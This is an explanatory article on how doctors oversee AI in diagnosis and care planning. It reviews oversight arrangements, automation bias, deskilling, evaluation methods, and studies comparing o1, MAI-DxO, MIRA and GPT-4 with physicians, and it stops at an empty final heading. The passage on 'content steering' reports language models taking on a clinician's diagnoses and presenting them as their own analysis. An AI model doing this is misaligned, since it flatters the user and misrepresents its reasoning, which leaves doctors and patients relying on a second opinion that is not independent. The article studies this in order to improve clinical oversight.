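# How doctors should use and oversee AI in diagnosis and care planning

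## How AI enters a clinical decision and what a reviewing doctor can do

Artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical care is software that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, a blood result or a written history, and returns a finding, a list of possible diagnoses, a warning or a draft document. Software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient counts as clinical decision support. Clinicians include doctors, nurses, clinical officers and others who treat patients. Much of the older decision support follows fixed rules, such as one that triggers an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Image-reading programs learn from large collections of labelled scans. The newest kind is the large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or o1, which is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language.

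Doctors' use of AI is uneven. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP view on digital and AI* (2026) reports a June 2025 survey in which 16% of 571 UK physicians used AI tools in their practice every day, 15% used them weekly, and 30% never did. When the college asked which clinical tasks AI supported in their organisation, 42% of 317 respondents named reading radiology and pathology images, 29% named drafting outpatient notes and letters, and 19% named decision support.

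The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that a clinician review AI output before anyone acts on it, as Toro-Tobon notes in *Clinician in the loop* (2026). The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) reports that AI systems increasingly match or exceed clinicians on some diagnostic benchmarks. Review is harder to justify for these systems than for ones that diagnose less accurately than doctors, because a doctor who overrides them may introduce an error instead of correcting one.

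### From breathlessness to a care plan

An invented patient, a 68-year-old woman, has become breathless over three weeks. She has type 2 diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Her doctor takes a history and learns that she now sleeps propped up on pillows, has swollen ankles, and buys ibuprofen for a sore knee. COPD alone could explain the breathlessness, but so could pneumonia, a clot in the lung, anaemia caused by the kidney disease, or heart failure.

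AI can first enter a clinical decision through an image-reading program, which marks an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. The doctor then types the patient's history and test results into an LLM, which returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Heart failure is ranked first, and an ultrasound scan of the heart confirms it.

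Besides naming the disease, the doctor still has to choose tests, treatment and follow-up, which is called management reasoning. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Andrew Parsons, a medical educator at the University of Virginia, illustrates the difference with two 68-year-old men who have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy, cannot bear to wait, and chooses treatment. The other has advanced heart failure, which threatens him sooner than the tumour does, so his doctor recommends monitoring. For the breathless woman, tablets that clear excess fluid should ease her breathing but can strain kidneys that already work poorly, so the dose and the blood tests depend on her existing kidney problem.

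AI can also enter this second half of the work. When the doctor prescribes, a checking program compares the order with the record and may warn of a conflict. An LLM can condense years of letters from two hospitals into a page. It can also draft the care plan, the written set of goals, treatments, monitoring and follow-up for the patient. An error in one step can cause an error in another. If the summary leaves out an old letter in which a kidney specialist advised against a drug, the plan may include that drug even though the diagnosis is right.

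### Four arrangements of oversight

A clinic can have the doctor make a judgement before seeing one of these outputs, after seeing it, or both, and the choice changes which errors the doctor can notice.

If a doctor writes down "COPD flare-up" before opening the AI's list and then finds heart failure at the top, the disagreement is obvious. Having an independent answer can help the doctor catch an AI suggestion that does not fit the patient, but the doctor's own first mistake is harder to catch. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings, and the rest saw the image and findings together. Those who answered first rarely changed their answer when the AI disagreed. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong,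 and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first did not make the task take longer. The study was small and used an image classifier, so it offers only a plausible warning for doctors using LLMs.

A doctor can also bias an LLM's second opinion by including their own opinion in the prompt. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, call this content steering, where the model adopts the clinician's diagnoses or plans and presents them as its own analysis. They tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published case records, with and without a clinician's reasoning attached. When that reasoning lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but there was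 barely any for Gemini 3 Pro. The models had been instructed to do their own analysis, so a doctor reading the reply would have little reason to suspect that it repeated the clinician's views. It seems wiser for doctors to ask for the model's list before telling it anything about their own.

In the reverse order, the AI goes first, and the physician receives the case and the predicted answer together before making the final decision. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) lists this among the most common ways of working in studies of AI-assisted decisions. Doctors can still catch an answer that contradicts the evidence at hand, such as "pneumonia" on an X-ray that looks clear, but it becomes difficult for them to think of a diagnosis that neither the AI nor their first impression suggests. In the veterinary study, agreement with the AI was strongest in this arrangement, and reliance on its wrong answers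 cancelled most of the benefit of its right ones, although the effect was minimal for life-threatening findings.

How much this matters probably depends on what the AI returns. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) hypothesizes that a doctor can easily check a marked region on an image by looking at it, whereas checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching one alone. It is also not settled that deciding before consulting the AI is safer for diagnosis. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who used the AI while they reasoned did about as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and in some cases better.

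A third possibility is that the AI stays silent unless it detects a problem. This interrupts the doctor least and leaves the whole decision in the doctor's hands until an alert appears. The doctor can catch a false alarm by looking up the drug, but a missed problem gives no prompt to check anything. For example, the woman's ibuprofen can worsen both heart failure and kidney disease, but the checking program cannot flag it because she bought it over the counter and the record does not list it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 senior medical students simulated prescribing tasks, each with one real error planted in it. The students missed the error in 49% of scenarios with no alert system and in 8% with correct alerts. When the system flagged a safe drug and stayed silent about the dangerous one, they missed the error in 78%, even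 though they had a drug reference on screen and instructions to double-check. Students are not experienced prescribers, and the faulty system failed every time, which no hospital would tolerate for long. Still, the students did worse with faulty software than with none, which is why Greengrass insists that the absence of an alert is not evidence that a disease is absent.

In the last arrangement, the AI drafts and the doctor approves. Visit notes, replies to patients' messages and care plans increasingly work this way. A doctor who was in the room can catch a wrong dose or a symptom the patient never mentioned, and such review is valuable. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are especially hard to find,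 because the reader has to notice what is missing. For example, a plan for the breathless woman might look sound but leave out a repeat kidney test. Greengrass describes a subtler omission, in which a summary keeps the diagnosis but drops the doubt about it, so the next doctor takes it as certain when nobody was sure. Writing also helps people remember, and AHRQ notes that clinicians who leave their notes to an AI scribe may recall less about the patient, which would give them less to check the draft against.

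Whichever arrangement a clinic chooses, the review can shrink to a click. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that time pressure and institutional constraints often reduce it to cursory approval. Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, name four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene. A doctor with ninety seconds per draft lacks the second, however skilled. (The legal duties of oversight are a separate matter and differ between countries.)

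### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. It can lead to errors of omission, which leave out something the patient needs, or errors of commission, which add something harmful or unnecessary. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, on heart tracings in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners. A system that rarely fails can make the problem worse, because people watch it less closely.

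Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when the machine has the better record. The term dates from 2015, when Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey applied it to forecasters who often chose a human over a more accurate statistical model. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* reports that some scholars use the term only when the person can recognise the algorithm as superior, while others count any basic disapproval of it. A likely clinical example comes from Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and experienced examiners switched to a wrong answer more often than beginners did. The study tentatively attributes this to aversion.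 However, *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* cites research in which people preferred an algorithm's advice to a human's.

The same doctor can show both tendencies, and together they explain how a doctor with an AI can do worse than the AI alone. Suppose that in 100 invented cases the doctor alone is right in 70 and the AI in 90. The AI is right in 24 of the doctor's 30 mistakes and wrong in 4 of the doctor's 70 correct answers. If the doctor accepts half of the good corrections and half of the bad ones, the doctor gains 12 correct answers and loses 2, for a total of 80. Telling doctors to trust the AI more would recover some of the 12 missed corrections but admit more of the bad ones, and telling them to trust it less would do the reverse. Doctors gain most by distinguishing good corrections from bad ones, so some researchers score the two kinds of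 case separately, as relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after routine use of AI. AHRQ gives the example of a radiologist who reads scans with AI support for so long that they gradually lose confidence or proficiency without it. Greengrass distinguishes deskilling from never-skilling, in which a trainee does not acquire the ability, and mis-skilling, in which a clinician adopts the system's errors. Direct evidence is limited, and Sánchez's search found only one study that measured deskilling. If the effect is real, it weakens every arrangement above, because each relies on the doctor knowing enough to disagree with the AI.

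### How researchers measure performance

The cheapest test is the scored vignette, a written patient case used outside the clinic. Doctors or models answer questions about the case, and experts score the answers against a fixed scheme, which might give marks for naming plausible diagnoses, citing the findings for and against each, and proposing sensible next steps. The results are easy to compare because everyone gets the same case. But someone has already collected the facts and chosen which to include, so the test doesn't measure those skills.

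Differential-diagnosis accuracy is narrower and measures only whether the list contains the right disease. Lopez and colleagues use two versions, one requiring the correct diagnosis to appear anywhere in the list and the other requiring it to be ranked first. If the breathless woman has heart failure and the list ranks it sixth, the list passes only the looser version, and a busy doctor may never read that far.

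Blinded expert review is closer to practice because specialists read notes from real visits. They don't know whether the clinician had AI help, and they look for errors in history-taking, diagnosis or treatment. They can judge only what is in the notes, so if AI makes notes fuller, the care may look better than it was.

The most demanding measure is patient outcomes in a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign which patients, clinicians or clinics get the AI, so that the groups should otherwise be alike, and then compare deaths, hospital admissions or symptoms. The Royal College of Physicians says better patient outcomes must be the primary measure of success for any clinical AI tool. Such trials are slow, and serious outcomes are often so rare that a trial needs thousands of patients, so many trials instead measure an intermediate endpoint, such as the number of cancers found.

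This research uses 95% confidence intervals throughout. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true effect, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. If AI raises doctors' scores by 4 points with an interval from −2 to 10, the data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a sizeable gain.

An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, so 1 means no difference. The odds are the number of people who had the event divided by the number who did not. If 20 of 100 patients suffer harm in one group and 10 of 100 in the other, the odds are 20/80 and 10/90. The odds ratio is therefore 2.25, slightly more than the ratio of the risks, which is 2.

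Good results on one measure may not carry over to the next, because each measure adds steps that the last one took for granted. A model may identify heart failure from a vignette that mentions swollen ankles, but in the clinic somebody has to ask about them. The doctor then has to believe the answer and adjust the treatment to the patient's kidney function. Even if a blinded reviewer approves the resulting note, the patient may still end up in hospital because she could not get to her blood tests. Better decisions can also leave outcomes unchanged, for instance when most patients in a clinic have minor illnesses that would have cleared up anyway.

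## An AI model compared with doctors on published and emergency cases

Researchers have tested diagnostic software on difficult written cases since 1959, when Ledley and Lusted proposed the method in *Science*. In April 2026, the journal published *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, in which Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues compared doctors with OpenAI's o1 series, models that work through a problem at length before answering. Five of the six experiments used written cases, and the sixth used the records of real emergency patients. The AI worked alone in all six, so they did not measure how well a doctor would do with o1's help.

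### Five experiments on written cases

The hardest cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes detailed accounts of patients whose illness was difficult to identify. The team gave 143 of them to o1-preview, an early version of the model, and asked for a differential diagnosis. The list included the right disease in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Because the journal had already published these cases, some might have been in the model's training data, so the researchers compared cases from before and after the training data's cutoff date. Accuracy was 79.8% before and 73.5% after, a gap that chance could easily explain.

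The researchers also asked the model which tests to order next. Two doctors compared its answers with what the patients' own doctors had done, and judged the model's choice correct in 87.5% of cases and unhelpful in 1.5%.

Another experiment used 20 teaching cases and a 10-point scale for how well reasoning was explained in writing. o1-preview earned a perfect score on 78 of 80 answers. Attending physicians, who have finished their training, did so on 28 of 80, and residents, who are still training, on 16 of 72. Clear notes are useful, but a clearly explained diagnosis can still be wrong. The same cases came with lists of "cannot-miss" diagnoses, dangerous conditions that a doctor has to consider at once. o1-preview included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the doctors or the older GPT-4.

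Two further experiments gave less decisive results. On six diagnostic cases never publicly released, o1-preview's median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual reference sources. The estimated difference was 20.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9, so six cases were too few to rule out that the model and the doctors performed equally well. In the other experiment, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. It did about as well as GPT-4, and its estimates varied much less than those of 553 clinicians who had answered the same questions.

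The gap was largest in management reasoning, which the team tested with five vignettes drawn from real patients, each followed by questions about what to do next. The median score was 89% for o1-preview and 34% for doctors with conventional resources such as web searches. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%.

These percentages are shares of the points available on a marking scheme that expert doctors drew up for an earlier study. A score of 34% does not mean that doctors mistreated two-thirds of their patients. For the breathless woman with heart failure, a scheme of this kind might give points for stopping the ibuprofen, choosing a drug to clear the fluid and booking a repeat kidney test. A doctor who would do all three but writes down only the drug loses points, whereas an LLM tends to write everything out. That may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of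 it, because the estimated difference was 48.4 points (interval 38.3 to 58.5). A bigger concern is that there were only five cases. The doctors' scores also came from the earlier study, so the graders did not mark their answers alongside o1-preview's.

### Seventy-six patients in a Boston emergency department

The emergency experiment used hospital records as staff had written them. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), describes the method in more detail. (The team dropped "superhuman" from the title before *Science* published the paper.) The team randomly selected patients who came to the emergency room of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covered 76 of them.

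The researchers took each patient's record at three decision points. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently the patient needs a doctor, the record held little more than age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note. After the emergency doctor's assessment, it also held a history, examination findings, blood results, scan reports and the doctor's own reasoning. At admission, it included notes from the team taking over. The researchers gave this text to o1, the older GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

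Two other doctors read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to determine what the illness had been. They then scored every list from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. To hide who had written each list, the team used software to spell out abbreviations and put all the lists in the same format. When asked to guess whether a list came from a human or an AI, one doctor answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time and the other 94.4%.

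| Decision point | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 led the better doctor by nine patients, 51 to 42. By admission, the lead had shrunk to two. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two decision points.

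The blinding and random selection make this the most convincing of the six experiments, but two doctors are a very small sample, and their results differed by as much as 9 percentage points. Both were internists, who mostly treat adults on wards and in clinics. Emergency doctors make early judgements from little information every day and might have done better at triage, where o1's lead was widest. The scoring also required considerable judgement, since the two raters initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists.

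From the second decision point onwards, the record o1 read included the reasoning of a doctor who had met and examined the patient. The comparison doctors read the same notes, so this did not give o1 an unfair advantage over them, but the rise from 67.1% to 81.6% depended on information that hospital staff had collected and interpreted.

### Microsoft's step-by-step system

Microsoft built its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) to gather the facts of a case before reasoning about them, as doctors usually must. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the system, turned 304 NEJM cases into exercises that start with two or three sentences about the patient. The system can then ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A separate LLM holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the system asks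 for it. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, this LLM generates a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was the wrong one to order.

MAI-DxO itself is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play five roles:

- One role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Another picks up to three tests that would best separate those diseases.
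- A challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- A cost-watcher argues for cheaper tests and against expensive ones that are unlikely to reveal much.
- A checker makes sure that the orders are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The system chooses its next step after a structured debate among the roles. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, without the five roles, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a brainwave recording, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked the patient about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

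*Science* published the peer-reviewed study in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 NEJM cases, against 36.1% for generalist doctors. On 325 emergency cases from a hospital database, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The tests MAI-DxO chose cost between a third and a half as much as those the doctors chose. These costs are estimates, and no hospital has yet saved money this way.

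The rules for the comparison doctors changed between the two versions. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues barred 21 doctors from using search engines, LLMs or any other online source, partly because the doctors could have found the published answers. They got 19.9% right. In the *Science* study, doctors could consult reference materials, and their accuracy was 36.1%. It is unclear how much of the difference comes from the reference materials, but the doctors in the preprint faced restrictions they would not accept at work.

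Even under the newer rules, the doctors worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a TechCrunch report, points out that the specialists or medical teams who would normally handle such complex cases did not take part. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer, for example, refers the patient to an oncologist instead of guessing its exact type. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital team.

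Most of the accuracy also comes from the underlying LLM. UA.News reports that GPT-5 with a short prompt solved 78.9% of the complex cases, at an estimated cost of $8,400 per case. MAI-DxO cut that cost by about $3,000 but raised accuracy by only about four percentage points, and it made no significant difference to either in the emergency cases. It helped weaker models far more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%.

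### An agent inside a simulated hospital record

MAI-DxO could order tests but had no patient record to work in. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published by Ferber and colleagues in *Nature* in 2026, describes MIRA, an agent that works inside a sealed, simulated electronic health record. An agent can carry out a series of actions without a person directing each one. MIRA can take a history, order and interpret tests, prescribe drugs and recommend admission. It has eleven tools and more than 85,000 options to choose from, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. MIRA outperformed experienced clinicians in the simulation, including on pneumonia and pancreatic cancer.

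MIRA's main advance is that it acts on its conclusions. A doctor can ignore a bad suggestion in a list, but a bad prescription in a live record could reach the patient unless somebody stopped it. A simulation can test whether the agent follows guidelines, but not how its prescriptions affect real patients. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre stresses that MIRA is a research system that hospitals do not yet use. EMJ's *EHR-integrated AI agent boosts clinical decisions* reports that Ferber and colleagues suggest such agents could do routine tasks under a defined level of supervision or recommend treatments for a doctor to approve.

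### Where other tests found models weak

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 LLMs on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, revealing each case in stages. A model had to list the possible diseases (the differential diagnosis), then choose tests, name the final diagnosis and plan treatment. Given all the facts of a case, the models got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. The models did worst at the differential diagnosis, where failure rates often exceeded 80%.

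That figure depends heavily on the scoring. Models had to select every option that applied, and an answer passed only if it included all the correct options and no wrong ones. Suppose the answer key for the breathless woman listed heart failure, pneumonia, a clot in the lung and anaemia. A model that left out anaemia would fail. The same answer would earn full marks in the Boston emergency study because it includes heart failure, which she actually has. Other figures from Rao and colleagues suggest that many of the failed lists were nearly correct. The models' average accuracy across all question types ranged from 81% to 90%, and they scored only about 8 percentage points lower on differential-diagnosis questions than on questions about tests.

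The two sets of results are mostly consistent. A model can often include the right disease in its list and still leave out others that a careful doctor would rule out. The "cannot-miss" test in the *Science* paper comes closest to measuring such omissions, and o1-preview showed no significant advantage over doctors on it. Rao argues in the press release that models struggle at the open-ended start of a case. o1 did do worse at triage than later on, but so did the two doctors, and o1 still outperformed them at triage.

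Rao and colleagues did not test any doctors, so nobody knows how many would have passed under the same strict rule. They claim that clinicians keep several possibilities open while LLMs settle on one too early, but they cannot establish that difference without testing clinicians. They also switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, which probably made some of the newer models perform worse.

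Still, an incomplete list of possible diseases can harm patients. In the study, a model that failed the first step still received the next batch of information, so it could recover from an early mistake and reach the right final answer. In a clinic, doctors won't order the test for a disease nobody has considered. Padding the list with unlikely diseases can also delay care. One of the researchers told Medical Economics that a stroke patient might wait an extra hour for treatment while the model worked through possibilities that didn't belong on the list.

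### Which models the researchers tested

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and o1 that December. It had replaced both by the time *Science* published the results, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. Rao and colleagues tested some newer models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, and finished their analysis in December 2025. MAI-DxO got its best results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The Decoder called the model MIRA runs on outdated when the MIRA paper appeared. By October 2026, developers had released newer models than any of these.

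Today's models would probably do at least as well on similar cases. Rao and colleagues found that newer releases generally beat older ones from the same company, but progress has been uneven. o1-preview more than doubled GPT-4's management score but was not clearly better on the cannot-miss diagnoses or the six unpublished cases. Old results are therefore a poor guide to exactly how well a current model would perform, especially on tasks where earlier models were weak.

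### From a higher score to better treatment

The evidence doesn't yet show that an AI which scores higher than doctors would also treat patients better, partly because the tests left out information that doctors normally have. In the *Science* experiments, both the AI and the doctors worked only from text. In practice, doctors also see how ill a patient looks and hear how they breathe, so the experiments removed one of their advantages.

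Brodeur and colleagues also accept that tests on tidied-up written cases may overstate how well models would handle messier information. In their emergency study, o1 did well on unedited records, which partly addresses this concern, but even those records contained only what staff had thought worth recording.

The choice of patients matters just as much. NEJM picks cases because they are difficult and instructive. Nori and colleagues note that none of their 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so their study couldn't measure false positives, where the AI finds a disease that is not there. The emergency study included only patients ill enough for the hospital to admit. If a model wrongly suspected a serious disease in 3% of people who don't have one, the problem would hardly show among very sick patients. But among 1,000 people with minor complaints, the model would send about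 30 for tests they don't need.

Peter Brodeur, one of the lead authors, told eWeek that unnecessary tests can lead to harm even when the final diagnosis is right (*OpenAI’s o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases*). The graders' scale in the 2024 preprint measured how closely a plan matched the real one and whether it would have helped. It had no specific penalty for extra tests, so a plan that included unnecessary ones could still score well. For one patient whose kidneys were losing too much phosphate, o1-preview proposed the blood test and the scan that had revealed the cause, but also a whole-body MRI, a bone scan, genetic tests and possibly a bone biopsy.

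Diagnosis is also only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues call their emergency study a proof of concept, because emergency doctors mostly have to decide who needs immediate treatment and who needs a bed. A doctor who stabilises a patient and sends them to the right ward may have done the job well without knowing the exact disease. None of these studies measured whether patients recovered sooner or avoided harm, and Brodeur's team calls for trials in real care. UA.News reports that Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital, in which consenting patients will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal treatment. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This would test the system on real patients, but the comparison wouldn't measure their health outcomes.

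Finally, separate scores for AI and doctors don't measure how well the two would do together. At triage, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients, and the better doctor was right about 42. If o1 was also right about all 42, the doctor would add no correct diagnoses. If o1 missed 15 of them, the two together would get 66 right, provided they always recognised which of them was correct.

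## Trials of doctors working with GPT-4

In late 2023, researchers at Stanford University, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and the University of Virginia began testing how well doctors perform with GPT-4, then among the strongest models available. They ran one trial on diagnosis and another on management reasoning. Some of the same researchers later ran a third, using software they had designed to compare the doctor's answer with the AI's. All three trials used vignettes, so no patient's treatment depended on the results.

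### Fifty doctors and six cases

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the diagnosis trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They recruited 26 attending physicians and 24 residents, most of them in internal medicine, and randomly gave half of them GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. Everyone could use their normal reference sources, such as Google or the medical site UpToDate. The doctors with GPT-4 got no lessons in writing prompts, because the researchers wanted to match conditions in hospitals, which were introducing chatbots with little or no user training.

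Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six unpublished cases describing real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against them, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Expert doctors marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Brodeur and colleagues later tested o1-preview on the same cases.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the trial did not show that GPT-4 helped, though a modest benefit remains possible. Doctors with GPT-4 finished each case about 82 seconds sooner on average, but that difference could also be due to chance.

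The researchers then gave GPT-4 the same six cases without a doctor, three times each, and submitted its answers unaltered for marking. Its median score was 92%. They estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the doctors without GPT-4, with an interval from 2 to 30. The interval is wide because GPT-4 produced only 18 answers. The Star's *AI chatbots defeated doctors at diagnosing illness* (2024) reports that Adam Rodman, who helped design the trial, had been confident that chatbots would help doctors with diagnosis, and said he was shocked by the result.

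### Ninety-two doctors and harder choices

Doctors did better in the management trial. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) gave half of 92 doctors GPT-4 and basic instructions on how to open and use it. The questions covered decisions with no single right answer, such as whether to biopsy a lung lump found by chance or repeat the scan later.

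The doctors received each of the five cases in stages and could not change earlier answers when new facts arrived. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjusting for differences between doctors and cases, the researchers estimated the benefit at 6.5 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Brodeur and colleagues, who later reused these cases and the marking scheme, quoted the median scores, which are slightly lower than the averages.

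GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, almost the same as the doctors who used it. The trial found no difference between them, but this comparison relied on only 25 AI answers. The interval for the difference ran from 9 points in the AI's favour to 7 points in the doctors' favour, so the result doesn't establish that they performed equally well.

The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer per case than the others, who took eleven and a half minutes. More time was associated with higher scores in both groups, but it explained little of GPT-4's benefit, which was still 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time. Adjusting for answer length reduced the benefit further, to 3.7 points (interval 0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, because if GPT-4 reminds a doctor of a useful blood test, the doctor has to write more to mention it.

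Wrong answers lost no marks, so a doctor could have scored well with a plan that contained something dangerous. To check for this, one reviewer rated every response for possible harm without knowing which group it came from. The reviewer judged that 7.7% of responses from doctors with GPT-4 could cause severe harm, compared with 7.5% from doctors without it. On this evidence, GPT-4 made the plans more complete but not noticeably safer or more dangerous.

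In the management trial, doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points above the control group, almost as well as GPT-4 alone, which scored about 7 points above it. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the control group, but doctors who used it scored only 2 points above. These estimates are too uncertain to compare exactly, but they suggest that doctors missed much of the help GPT-4 could have given them with diagnosis.

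### Why the diagnosis trial led to a call for training

The doctors and the researchers had used the same model, so Goh and colleagues looked for the cause in how each group had used it. LLMs can give different answers when the wording of a request changes. The researchers had refined their prompt over several rounds, following published advice about stating the task, context and instructions, while the doctors had to improvise. Goh and colleagues suggested that training doctors to write better prompts might improve their performance, or that hospitals could build ready-made prompts into their software.

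Andrew Parsons, one of the researchers, says in UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* that the results likely mean "we need formal training in how best to use AI."

The trial could not show that training works, because none of the doctors received any. Its closest evidence comes from comparing doctors by their experience with chatbots. Among doctors who already used chatbots at least monthly, those with GPT-4 scored 5 points higher than those without it, while among less experienced doctors there was almost no difference. The confidence intervals were so wide that this pattern could easily be due to chance. Trials in Pakistan have since tested doctors who received training.

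Training is also only one possible remedy, and whether it would work depends on what went wrong. If the doctors' prompts were poor, software could supply better ones. If they used GPT-4 like a search engine, a five-minute demonstration might be enough. But if they read good advice and rejected it, better prompts would not solve the problem.

### What the chat logs show

Prompts matter for some users. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab, but gave worse results than a Google search when volunteers from the public used them, because of how the volunteers wrote their prompts. The doctors, however, had a complete case on the screen and could paste it straight into GPT-4.

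*Diagnosis* (2024), a blog post, quotes a New York Times report that only a fraction of the doctors realised they could paste the whole case into GPT-4 and ask for a full answer. This became a popular explanation for the result. If it is right, doctors who pasted in the whole case should have scored higher.

Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) tested that prediction in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, using the saved conversations from both trials. They sorted 95 diagnosis cases and 158 management cases by how much of the case the doctor had entered. Some doctors pasted the whole case, some pasted selected parts, some wrote their own summary, and some typed short questions as they would into a search engine. Pasting the whole case and asking short questions were the most common approaches.

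The researchers had expected higher scores when the chatbot was given more information, but none of the four approaches did better than the others. Doctors who gave GPT-4 the full case, as the researchers had, gained no clear advantage. Using it like a search engine or giving it less than the full case is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

However, the doctors chose their own approach, and their choice may have depended on the case. In interviews, some said they asked short questions when they had a good idea of the answer and only needed a detail. If doctors pasted in the whole case mainly when they were stuck, pasting could have helped them even if their scores were only average. Siden and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also could not reliably classify how the doctors worded their instructions, so the researchers' prompt may still have worked better because of its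 wording.

The interviews also suggest that some doctors deliberately limited their use of the chatbot. One disliked pasting in the whole case because it felt like outsourcing their thinking, and another assumed that a long case would overwhelm the chatbot. A demonstration could correct the assumption about long cases. The worry about outsourcing one's thinking is a reasonable concern about deskilling, and doctors who share it may not want to use the chatbot more fully even after they learn how.

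### Whether doctors refuse to change their minds

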